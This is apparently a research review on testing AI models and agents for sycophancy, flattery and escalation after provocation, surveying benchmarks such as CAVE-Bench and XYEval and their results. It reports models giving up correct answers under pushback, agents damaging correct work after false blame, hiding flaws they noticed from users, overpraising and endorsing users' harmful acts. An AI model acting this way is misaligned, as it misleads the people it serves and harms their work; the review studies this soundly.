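| A | 80% | 3.5% | 35.5% | 9.9% |
| B | 20% | 3.5% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| C | 95% | 7.0% | 35.5% | 8.4% |

B looks three times as sycophantic as A when judged by overall adoption, although the two respond to pressure identically. C looks the least sycophantic, even though it is the most likely to abandon an answer it knows. A developer who trained B to resist users more firmly would be mistaking a lack of ability for a tendency to give in. Leaving out the questions in between simplifies the arithmetic, but if they were included, ability would affect the score in another way.

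On deep puzzles, Grok-4.3 adopted the wrong answer in 10.5% of conversations and Claude-Sonnet-5 in 19.2%. The lower rate isn't evidence that Grok-4.3 is firmer, because it solved none of these puzzles reliably, so its score doesn't measure whether it would give up an answer it knew.

Rankings also depend on the mix of questions. Qwen3.5-397B never asserted an unknowable quantity, while Gemini-3-Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. On contested policy the order reversed, with 21.4% for Qwen and 2.3% for Gemini. Across all the tasks, Kendall's $W$ for the model rankings was 0.53, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A buyer should therefore look at results for the kind of question their agent will face, with the questions the model can solve separated from those it can't.

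### The form and timing of the push

When the user simply repeated the wrong answer, the adoption rate across all questions was 15.0%. It was 12.9% when the user added a fallacy and 13.2% when the user added an emotional statement. Individual versions ranged from 9.1%, when the user said the model must agree or did not care about helping, to 17.4%, when the user said everyone else agreed. Every version also repeated the wrong answer, so these figures show how little the extra sentence added.

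Of the 2,453 adoptions present at the end of a conversation, 84.0% began with the model's reply to the first push, 9.3% with its reply to the second, and 6.6% with its reply to the third. A test with one push would therefore catch most of them.

Scoring only the last reply can miss concessions that a model later withdraws. GPT-5.6-Luna finished 12.5% of its deep-puzzle conversations with the user's answer, but endorsed it at some point in 59.8%. When the eight models withdrew a concession on a question with a known answer, they returned to the correct answer only 23% of the time. For an agent that can act after any message, how often it concedes at any point in a conversation matters more than how often it ends with the user's answer.

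### Consistent answers and known answers

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) also separate yielding from uncertainty, but they measure consistency instead of correctness. They asked seven models ten-option multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. Most models answered every question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 answered a smaller set 50 times. They summarised the spread of answers as entropy, $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the share of samples that chose option $a$. Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the model splits evenly between two options.

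In the pressure test, the model chose from four options, then had to keep its choice or switch to a new option, which was always wrong. Models switched more often when their neutral answers had varied. Across the four question sets, average switch rates ranged from 29.9% to 39.6% for questions with varied answers and from 10.1% to 29.0% for questions with identical answers. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics, the rates were 77.2% and 7.0%, respectively.

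Guo and colleagues conclude that the usual measurements overestimate sycophancy because they include uncertain answers. But dropping the uncertain questions lowered the overall rate by only 2 to 3 points, because much of the yielding happened on questions where the model had always given the same answer.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so this need not conflict with the 3.5% flip rate on deep puzzles. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the first answer was correct, so their figures for consistent answers include models that swapped one mistake for another. They also asked for an immediate answer without working and explicitly offered the choice to switch. Identical answers therefore show that a model has a settled response, but abandoning that response counts as a flip only if it was correct.

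The two experiments also found different effects of authority. Guo and colleagues found that models generally yielded more when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, a user's claim of expertise raised adoption only from 15.0% to 15.9%. One plausible reason is that the expert was a third party in the first experiment and the user in the second. Tests of an agent that receives messages from managers or specialists should include suggestions from such people.

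### What reasoning protects

At maximum reasoning, neither model that Yang and colleagues tested adopted a wrong answer on the reasoning questions, in 548 conversations for Claude-Sonnet-5 and 648 for GPT-5.6-Luna. With reasoning off, their rates of adopting wrong answers on the deep puzzles were 19.2% and 12.5%, respectively. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude-Sonnet-5's improvement, because its missing replies came mostly from the largest problems. On conversations available in both settings, its adoption rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

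More reasoning helped here because it let the models solve the puzzles. It may not help when a model defers to the user in its reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that take images as well as text and reason before they answer. Each model faced pressure only on questions it had answered correctly once without pressure. When the pressure was included in the question, the models adopted the wrong answer at average rates ranging from 17.0% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 59.6% for Mistral-Small-4. Simply stating the wrong answer was the most effective form of pressure overall, which again suggests that elaborate persuasion adds little.

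The researchers then tested whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answer. They took questions on which a model had yielded to all five forms of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced earlier, and let it answer again with the user's pushback still in place. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, but in only 31.4% on PathVQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about pathology images. The correct reasoning apparently helped more on MathVision because it gave the model a worked derivation to follow, while judging an image involves little derivation.

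Many of the correct baseline answers on PathVQA may also have been lucky guesses. The models answered between 79 and 99 of its 150 questions correctly, and guessing would give about 75. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 got 94 right. If it knew some answers and guessed the others at even odds, it knew 38 and guessed another 56 correctly. Under repeated questioning, it conceded to the user in its reasoning in 95.7% of the PathVQA cases. Much of this would probably count as deference by Yang and colleagues' standard.

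### Does agentic scaffolding amplify sycophancy?

Jittham (2026) argues in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* that the feedback loops of agent systems make sycophancy worse. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave verdicts when simply asked, after the question "Are you sure?", after a user contradicted them, and after listing reasons for and against. The experiment did not use agents, and Jittham acknowledges that the scaffolding was simulated and the models had no tools.

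The paper's figures are inconsistent. Its main measure is the share of reviews that a model calls genuine. When the user contradicted the model, this share rose by an average of 12.8 points according to the text, but the results for the six models average 11.2. Accuracy reportedly fell by 6.3 points, but the models changed from a right to a wrong verdict on 19.4% of reviews and from wrong to right on about 6.0%. With only two possible verdicts, that should have lowered accuracy by about 13.4 points, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

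The measure also captures sycophancy poorly. The user always contradicted the model, so a model that first called a review genuine and then gave in would lower the share called genuine. Jittham describes the contradiction as false pressure, but it was correct whenever the model had been wrong. Models averaged only 60.4% accuracy before any pressure, so this happened about 40% of the time, and many of the correct answers they abandoned may have been guesses.

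The conditions without a user's opinion come closer to testing the claim about feedback loops. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points after "Are you sure?" and by 3.5 after the model listed reasons on both sides. These losses are small, come from the same inconsistent data, and measure only the effect of extra turns in a chat, so the paper gives no good reason to expect a harness alone to make an agent more sycophantic.

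### When a concession becomes an action

Testers have to look at an agent's actions to find out how pushback affects it. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) measures how often an agent turns a user's wrong assertion into a wrong function call. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage to finished work. In its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, an agent has completed a task correctly or inherited correct work, and a message or file then falsely blames that work for a later problem. The workspace contains evidence in favour of the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

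In one of the 365 tasks, an infrastructure leader blames a website's certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and recognised that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. The benchmark measures the harm by replaying 60 connection attempts, all of which succeed with the original setting and fail without it. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

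Across 14 models running in Claude Code, false accusations led the agent to damage existing work in 12.5% of runs for Claude-Sonnet-5 and up to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. A chat test that scored these models on what they conceded would have missed much of this harm. Claude-Sonnet-5 accepted the blame in only 3.5% of runs, well below its rate of damage. Claude-Opus-5 cited the evidence for the existing work and then damaged it in 11.5% of all its runs, or more than half of the runs in which it did damage.

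Agents used evidence to resist pushback 7 percentage points less often when they had built and checked the work in the same session than when they had inherited it.

The harness affected some models much more than others. Grok-4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in another harness, OpenCode. MiniMax-M3 did so in 41.7% of runs in Claude Code and 30.0% in Hermes, while GPT-5.6-Sol stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in all four harnesses. The differences for Grok-4.5 and MiniMax-M3 are much larger than the 2–3 points that GuardianAgentBench found between frameworks, so a result from one harness may not hold in another.

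CAVE-Bench cannot show how much of the damage comes from the accusation itself, because its main results have no matching runs with a neutral follow-up, such as a request to review the finished work. An agent that tends to change its work whenever someone asks would look sycophantic. Mao and colleagues also leave justified accusations to later work, so an agent that refused every change, even a needed one, would score perfectly on the harm measure.

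A concession can also affect later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested personal agents by giving them a claim in one chat and asking related questions in a new one. The agents could carry the claim over only by saving it in their notes. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had.

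The agents chose what to save, so the gap may partly reflect claims they already found convincing. Editing the stored note reduced later reliance on the claim from 36.3% to 30.3% for one model in one framework, which supports a causal effect smaller than the gap. The claims were mostly preferences and judgements about social situations, so this is weaker evidence about an agent that gives up a checkable fact.

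### How far the chat results carry over

The closest agent counterpart to a flip rate comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user, such as a fix in the wrong file. They then looked at tasks each model had solved without the suggestion and calculated how much of that success it lost:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
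|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 13.6% | 38.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 13.1% | 28.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 25.0% | 50.0% |

These losses are much larger than the 3.5% flip rate on deep puzzles, but some of them are due to chance, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it on another try. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, failed 6.5% of the tasks it had solved before on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, while its overall score rose from 61.5% to 63.0%. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 25.5% on previously solved tasks but only 9.1% overall. The suggestion also came with the original request, so the agent had no earlier answer to give up.

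The difficulty of checking an answer seems to matter for agents too. Wu and colleagues told two models always to follow the user's wrong suggestions on SWE-bench Verified. The models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the tasks, because they could run tests and correct themselves. A customer-service agent usually can't run a test to check a customer's mistaken belief. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, success rates fell by a quarter to a half.

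The finding about early concessions also carries over, at least for the three Gemini models tested. When the simulated user kept insisting until the agent explained why the suggestion was wrong, the relative loss in performance never grew by more than 5 points.

Maximum reasoning protects models completely on puzzles, but not on agent tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 still lost between 13.6% and 25.5% of its success on tasks it had previously solved. Agents often fail even after noticing the problem. On τ²-bench, the Gemini models recognised a policy conflict or a flaw in the suggestion in about 92% of runs, but failed to tell the user in 23.0% to 33.8% of those runs, depending on the model. A model only has to find the answer to finish a puzzle, while an agent must also object and then act consistently with its objection.

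Some of the measured failures may not be sycophancy. In one retail conversation, a customer who had asked to change an order said, "Let's just cancel the order instead," and confirmed the cancellation. The agent complied, which the benchmark counted as a failure because the original task was to modify the order. A human assistant might reasonably have cancelled the order too.

To measure flips in an agent, a tester could let it finish a task correctly and then send one of three follow-ups: a neutral request to review the work, a false accusation, or a justified correction. Running each follow-up several times from the same saved state would show how often the agent changes correct work without pressure, how much more often it does so when falsely accused, and whether it still fixes real mistakes. If the agent takes an action it cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the test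 should score that first change, even if the agent later takes back its concession.

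## Flattery: when an agent drifts towards its user

When an agent calls a user's complaint letter "beautifully argued", or assures a manager that shouting at a colleague was justified, there is usually no correct answer to compare its response with. A tester first has to decide what to measure. The agent may praise the user, endorse what the user did, or change its own decisions because the user praised it. A model can do any of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

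Some evaluations merge different kinds of sycophancy. The grading prompt in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a judge model give a single true-or-false label for outsized praise, unsolicited compliments and giving up a position after pushback. An agent that writes "Brilliant question!" and then corrects the user gets the same label as one that abandons a right answer after pushback, although the second does far more damage.

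### When the agent praises the user

Praise is excessive only in relation to what the person did and what one would expect of them. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more enthusiasm than an engineer who solves the same one. *Sycophantic Praise* builds this into a measure. It scores the quality of the user's contribution, $V$, and the ability one would expect of that user, $E$, each between 0 and 1, and sets the warranted amount of praise at

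$$W = \alpha\,\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)).$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ come from human judgements of which replies overdid the praise. A second model marks each sentence of a reply for praise and its intensity, and these marks add up to the observed amount $P$. The excess is $\max(0, P - W)$, so a reply with too little praise counts as zero. The researchers compute the excess separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combine the three.

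The rate of excessive praise depends heavily on the subject. Human annotators found it in none of GPT-5.4's replies on economics questions and in 49.6% of its replies to users' moral reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.8% and 29.6%. Models also adjusted their praise very little to what the user had earned. In the least deserving tenth of GPT-5.4's cases, warranted praise was 0.04 and actual praise was 0.43. In the most deserving tenth, warranted praise was 8.12 and actual praise was only 1.87.

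Asking for an opinion makes the problem worse. The researchers sent each contribution once on its own and once followed by "What do you think?":

| Model | Excessive praise, no question | Excessive praise, opinion requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The choice of grader also matters. The full measure scored an AUROC of 0.919 against the researchers' own labels, compared with 0.851 for simply adding up the praise and 0.700 for a GPT-5.4 judge that saw the whole conversation. Two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing of the framework also labelled replies. Against their labels, the measure scored 0.843 and the judge 0.699. But the teachers agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.581, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a tester should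 expect disagreement about borderline cases.

### When the agent endorses what the user did

The largest comparison with human judgement is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026). They gave 11 models three sets of personal questions and calculated an endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that approved of the user's action among those that took a clear position on it.

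| Questions | Number | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Posts to a Reddit forum where the community blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Press accounts differ on whether this means percent or percentage points, but the data show that it means points. In the earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the counts for each model on the advice questions. Humans approved in 39.1% of clear-cut replies and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%. The models' average is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The 49 is a rough summary rather than a measured difference, since it appears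 to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 from the three sets, one of which has no human comparison.

The endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no clear position, which made up between 57% and 86% of the models' replies to the advice questions. With all replies included, GPT-4o explicitly approved of the user's action in 19.4% of its replies, modestly more than the 12.3% for humans. The gap in explicit disapproval was much larger, at 1.8% for GPT-4o and 19.2% for humans. Most of the difference is therefore that GPT-4o criticized users less often, which a tester who counts only endorsements would miss. However, the human replies came from professional columnists and the top-voted comments on Reddit, and these may be blunter than what a friend would say.

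The Reddit result needs a control before it can count as sycophancy. The community blamed the poster in every post in the set, so a model answering at random would side with the user half the time, and the models did so 51% of the time on average. A tester could distinguish leniency towards the user from poor moral judgement by adding posts where the community cleared the poster, or by retelling the same quarrel from the other person's side. If a model clears whichever person is asking, it is siding with the user.

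### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Afterwards they rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who got sycophantic responses and people who got critical ones.

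| Experiment | People | Also varied | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute | 801 | Reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Both outcomes depended on whether the reply took the user's side. A warm tone made no significant difference to either, and neither did labelling the reply as human. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic one.

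These effects are differences between two extremes. In the live chat, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite, whatever the user described. They included no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore cannot separate how much the flattery raised people's confidence from how much the criticism lowered it. The conflicts in the live chat were deliberately ambiguous, so the critical model was not necessarily right. Participants reported their intentions straight after one conversation, and the researchers did not check whether they later apologised.

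The sycophantic condition was at least realistic. Given the same conversation histories, the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 both endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the model instructed to flatter. Those histories included the experimental model's earlier replies, which may have led the ordinary models to endorse more than they otherwise would have.

### When the user praises the agent

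None of this work tests whether praise from the user changes what the agent does. Cheng and colleagues varied how the model treated the user, and *Sycophantic Praise* varied only the user's ability, the quality of the work and whether the user asked for an opinion. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, argue that people rarely flatter AI systems because they gain nothing by it. They offer no data, and the reasoning is weaker for an agent that can issue refunds or approve expenses.

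The closest evidence suggests that flattery has a small effect. In the pushback conversations of Yang and colleagues, models adopted a user's wrong answer no more often when the user added an emotional statement. But those statements didn't praise the model, and the models had no tools. It is still unclear whether compliments change an agent's decisions, so anyone deploying an agent that can hand out money or permissions should test this directly.

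A test for flattery has to separate the effect of praise from the effect of what the user is asking for. "You're the only one who understands that my plan can't fail" is a compliment, but it also shows which answer the user wants. The tester can write four versions of the same message at equal length: plain, with a compliment, with a claim about the right answer, and with both. Suppose a refund agent wrongly pays 5% of customers who ask plainly, 6% who add a compliment, 15% who wrongly insist that they qualify, and 30% who do both. The compliment adds one percentage point to a plain request and 15 points to a false claim. A tester who compared only the first and last versions would attribute the whole 25-point increase to praise, even though the false claim alone adds 10 points.

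### Agreement and praise inside the model

If agreement and praise came from one mechanism, a test for either would do for both. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for that mechanism in the activity of open-weight models. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers collected these lists for conversations that contained a behaviour and for conversations that did not, and subtracted one average from the other:

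$$w = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no behaviour}).$$

The result is a direction in the model's activity associated with the behaviour. If the average list were (3, 1) with praise and (1, 1) without it, the praise direction would be the difference, (2, 0), since only the first number changes. Real lists have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. The researchers found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They used simple sums and factual questions that the models could demonstrably answer correctly.

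The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreeing with a truth and agreeing with a falsehood had nearly the same direction (0.99), but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. So the model represents agreement in its early layers but distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement only in later ones. The researchers wrote the praise themselves and used very simple claims, so a model may separate these behaviors less clearly in ordinary conversation.

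A direction can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. To test for causation, the researchers added a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it was answering, $h' = h + \alpha w$. Steering towards praise in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the rate of praise by 38.75 points on average across layers, and the rate of the more affected kind of agreement by 7.89 points. In the Qwen model the figures were 9.34 and 0.42. The separation is strong but not complete, and it held when the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours from the model's activity before steering.

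Training a model to stop agreeing with false claims may therefore not stop it from complimenting users. The two behaviors could still appear together in deployed models, because training that rewards both would increase both.

### How training turns approval into agreement

The training explanation introduced at the start has three steps: people prefer agreement, the reward model learns that preference, and optimisation amplifies it. Any of these steps can fail, which is why the outcome differs between models.

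There is decent evidence for the first step. A 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more willing to return to a model that had sided with them, though they were judging replies about themselves, which may have affected the results. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with feedback buttons in a chat application. They reason that people who share a misconception will favour the reply that repeats it, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

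For the second step, a majority preference for agreement is not enough. In the Bradley-Terry model, what counts is the average log-odds with which an agreeing reply beats a correcting one:

$$B = \text{mean}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing reply wins})}{P(\text{correcting reply wins})}\right].$$

Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections, nine vague and one excellent. They prefer the agreeing reply to each vague correction 60% of the time, which gives agreement a log-odds of 0.41. They prefer the excellent correction 99% of the time, which gives agreement a log-odds of −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the reward model learns to favour correction slightly, although most raters preferred the agreeing reply in nine of the ten comparisons. Good examples of disagreement in the training data can outweigh many mild preferences for being agreed with.

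The third step depends on the highest-scoring replies as well as the average, so a few very appealing sycophantic replies are enough for optimisation to increase sycophancy. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a simple way to optimise, the system generates $N$ replies and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 20% of a model's replies agree with a false claim, and half of these score higher than every correcting reply while the other half score lower. Agreeing and correcting replies then have the same average rank, but the chance that the returned reply agrees is $1 - 0.9^N + 0.1^N$, which is 20% for one sample, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen.

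Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good support for the mechanism, and it also shows that preference training pushes towards the truth on most such questions. The model was explicitly instructed to agree or correct, so the share could differ for replies it produces without such instructions.

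The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits this account. Shapira and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. But the tendency existed before the update. The November 2024 version that Cheng and colleagues tested already approved of the user in 91.3% of its clear-cut replies to advice questions. A steady habit of not criticising can go uncorrected for months because it is less noticeable than a sudden increase in flattery.

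### Drift over long conversations and stored memory

Sycophantic drift means that sycophancy grows over a conversation, but most of the evidence so far concerns its level rather than its growth. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, ordinary models already endorsed users at high rates, which left little room for an increase. In the pushback experiments, most lasting concessions also began at the first push. A long transcript full of flattery may therefore come from a model that was flattering from the start.

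There are still reasons to expect sycophancy to grow over a conversation. One is the claim in the title of Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Vennemeyer and colleagues note the study's finding that agreeing with the user and adopting the user's perspective respond differently to long conversations, so a single drift score could miss one of them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes press reports of people whose speculative late-night chats led to consuming beliefs over days or weeks. In some, the user asked for a sanity check or mentioned losing sleep, and the assistant carried on as enthusiastically as before. These cases have no control condition and came to light because they ended badly, so they cannot show how common drift is. They do suggest that a test should include a point at which the user's situation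 changes and the right response changes with it.

One existing benchmark, SYCON-Bench, tracks conversations over several turns and records the turn at which a model first stops challenging a user's false assumption, and how often it reverses its position. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the Qwen model towards agreement with false claims, it stopped challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, while its rate of praise did not change.

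The experiments on personal agents showed that memory can carry sycophancy about users' claims from one conversation into the next, and it could do the same with flattery. If an agent records "the user's pricing strategy is strong" after a friendly chat, a later session will receive that sentence as background information, with nothing to show that it began as a compliment. This would be both a propensity failure, because the model produced the compliment, and a harness failure, because the memory system stored it as a fact.

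To measure drift, a tester can ask the same question at several points, each time in a copy of the conversation so that the question does not affect what follows. In the business-plan example, the tester could ask "What is the chance that this plan fails within two years?" in a fresh conversation, after twenty friendly and admiring messages, after twenty neutral messages of the same length, and in a new conversation that keeps the stored memory. Suppose the agent calls the plan safe in 40% of fresh conversations, 55% of long neutral ones and 70% of long admiring ones. Length then accounts for 15 points and admiration for another 15. If the figure is 50% in new conversations that keep the stored memory of the admiring user, 10 points have carried over through that memory, and deleting it should remove them.

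The messages must not contain new evidence about the plan. If the user mentions that a large customer has signed a contract, for example, the agent should become more optimistic.

### Tendency, inability or what the user needs

The evidence that overpraise is a propensity failure is fairly good. The models almost never overpraised economics or chemistry answers, so they can avoid it. But they may overpraise moral reasoning because they cannot tell good work from mediocre. A tester can check by asking the model to grade the same text against a rubric without telling it who the author is. If the model gives a low mark there but tells the author the work is "strong and nuanced", it can recognise the work's flaws, and the overpraise is a propensity failure.

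Endorsement is harder to classify. When Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to disapprove, it did so politely and consistently, which proves that it can criticise a user. But the instruction told it what to conclude, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could work out who was at fault, and the roughly 50/50 result on the Reddit posts leaves room for doubt. Ability is hardly relevant where no answer is correct, as with the personal choices that models endorsed in 77.0% of pushback conversations. A tester can still establish whether the verdict changes with who is asking, how warmly they ask, or how long they have been talking. Such changes are evidence of a tendency even when nobody knows the right verdict.

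A reasonable objection is that some accommodation is good service. *Sycophantic Praise* cites psychological research in which praise increased motivation and persistence, and a grieving user who asks for comfort does not need criticism of their decisions. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained both when ChatGPT was too affirming and when it later became cold, and that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. They want developers to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. In this mode, users would choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, helps them think or challenges them, and could always overrule it.

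The objection is right about tone but much weaker about substance. People's preference for the flattering model is poor evidence that they needed it, since the same people became less willing to repair their relationships. Du and colleagues distinguish empathy, which aims at understanding, from sycophancy, which aims to please for the speaker's own benefit. They also accept that AI systems have no self-interest, so a tester cannot use motive to tell the two apart. Anderson and colleagues draw a more usable distinction between supporting a person ("that sounds exhausting") and endorsing their account of events ("you were right to walk out").

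For an agent, it helps to apply that line to actions. The *EUDAIMONIA* rubric exempts flattery that the user explicitly asked for, for example by saying "always agree with me". That exemption is sensible for a chat companion whose user wants uncritical support. An agent that reviews code or approves refunds should be able to follow the same request in how it words its replies, while still making the decision it would have made without the request.

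## Provocation: when an agent escalates after hostility, guilt or rejection

An agent can escalate in words, by insulting or threatening someone, or in actions, by doing something drastic with its tools. Ending a conversation after several abusive messages may be reasonable, but publishing an attack on a volunteer who declined a code contribution is not. A tester should write down which responses would be proportionate before running the test, because a dramatic transcript can easily make a reasonable response look like escalation.

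Many people insult AI systems at some point, but few of their messages are insults. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines 777,453 English conversations from a 2023 site where people compare models. After correcting for false alarms, it estimates that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the model. That figure includes attempts to override the model's rules as well as insults. The site attracts people who want to test a model's limits, so the rate may be different among other users, such as a shop's customers.

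### Predicting a quarrel or taking part in one

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, took five filmed arguments over parking spaces from YouTube and had ChatGPT 4.0 supply replies turn by turn. At each step, the model received the argument so far and the latest human remark. The researchers scored the rudeness of each reply as

$$2c + w + p + z,$$

where $c$ is the number of stock insulting or threatening phrases, $w$ is the number of rude words, $p$ is 1 if the reply targets the other person as "you", and $z$ is the reply's length on a standardised scale. "You idiot" scores 4 before length: 2 for the insulting phrase, 1 for the rude word and 1 for "you".

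The humans were about half a point ruder than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's replies became ruder as the arguments went on, by about one point every 15 turns, roughly the value of one extra swear word. The printed interval for this slope, 0.1 to 0.14, is probably a misprint because it does not contain the estimate of 0.08. Some replies contained crude insults, and one threatened to scratch the other driver's car. Sarcasm and other indirect rudeness appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the humans' turns. The score excludes this indirect rudeness, so it understates how hostile ChatGPT was compared with the humans.

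Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a heated conversation can override a model's moral safeguards. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes further and says that AI systems can learn to "seek revenge". Both claims are doubtful because the researchers asked ChatGPT to predict what an angry motorist would say next in a parking dispute. Their instruction was "Give me the most plausible response by Xn to Yn", where X and Y stood for people in the argument. Nobody had insulted ChatGPT. The accurate answer in a real parking dispute is often an insult, and human arguments tend to get ruder as they continue, so accurate predictions would get ruder too.

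Other details in the paper suggest that the model was simulating a quarrel. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain a reply, it discussed the speaker in the third person, writing that "C has two main options". At some points it first asked for confirmation that the material belonged to an academic project. When a second driver joined one dispute, ChatGPT predicted the driver would say "Jesus, get a grip", but the real driver had said "Excuse me" and politely asked someone to move. Tantucci and Culpeper count this as AI behaving worse than a human, but it could equally be a poor prediction.

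The researchers defend their method by noting that they did not ask ChatGPT to reproduce the original conversations and that it answered each turn freely. This rules out copying, but the model may still have been role-playing, because every request named the character who was speaking. A better test would give the model the same transcript with three instructions: predict C's next remark, write the best remark C could make, or reply as an assistant whom A is insulting. If the threats appear only under the first instruction, they show that the model can imitate C, but they are weak evidence of how it treats its own users.

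The result still matters for an agent that drafts messages for an angry user, because the experiment used a similar task. A tester could check whether such an agent writes the threat, softens it, or asks the user first.

### When the model is the one insulted

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 with five-turn conversations in which the user abused the model itself. The user began with an ordinary request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing, then escalated from frustration to an insult, personal abuse and finally sustained abuse. Each model had 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Three other models labelled the replies.

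The main measure was hard disengagement, in which the model says that it will not continue and offers no way to resume. In the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 24 of 48 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. The other four models never did, but they differed greatly in whether they kept working:

| Model | Hard disengagement in the last turn | Task-related work in the last turn |
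|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

Both Claude models said in every final reply that they were still available. A tester who counted only hard disengagement would rate all four models the same, although two of them had mostly stopped working.

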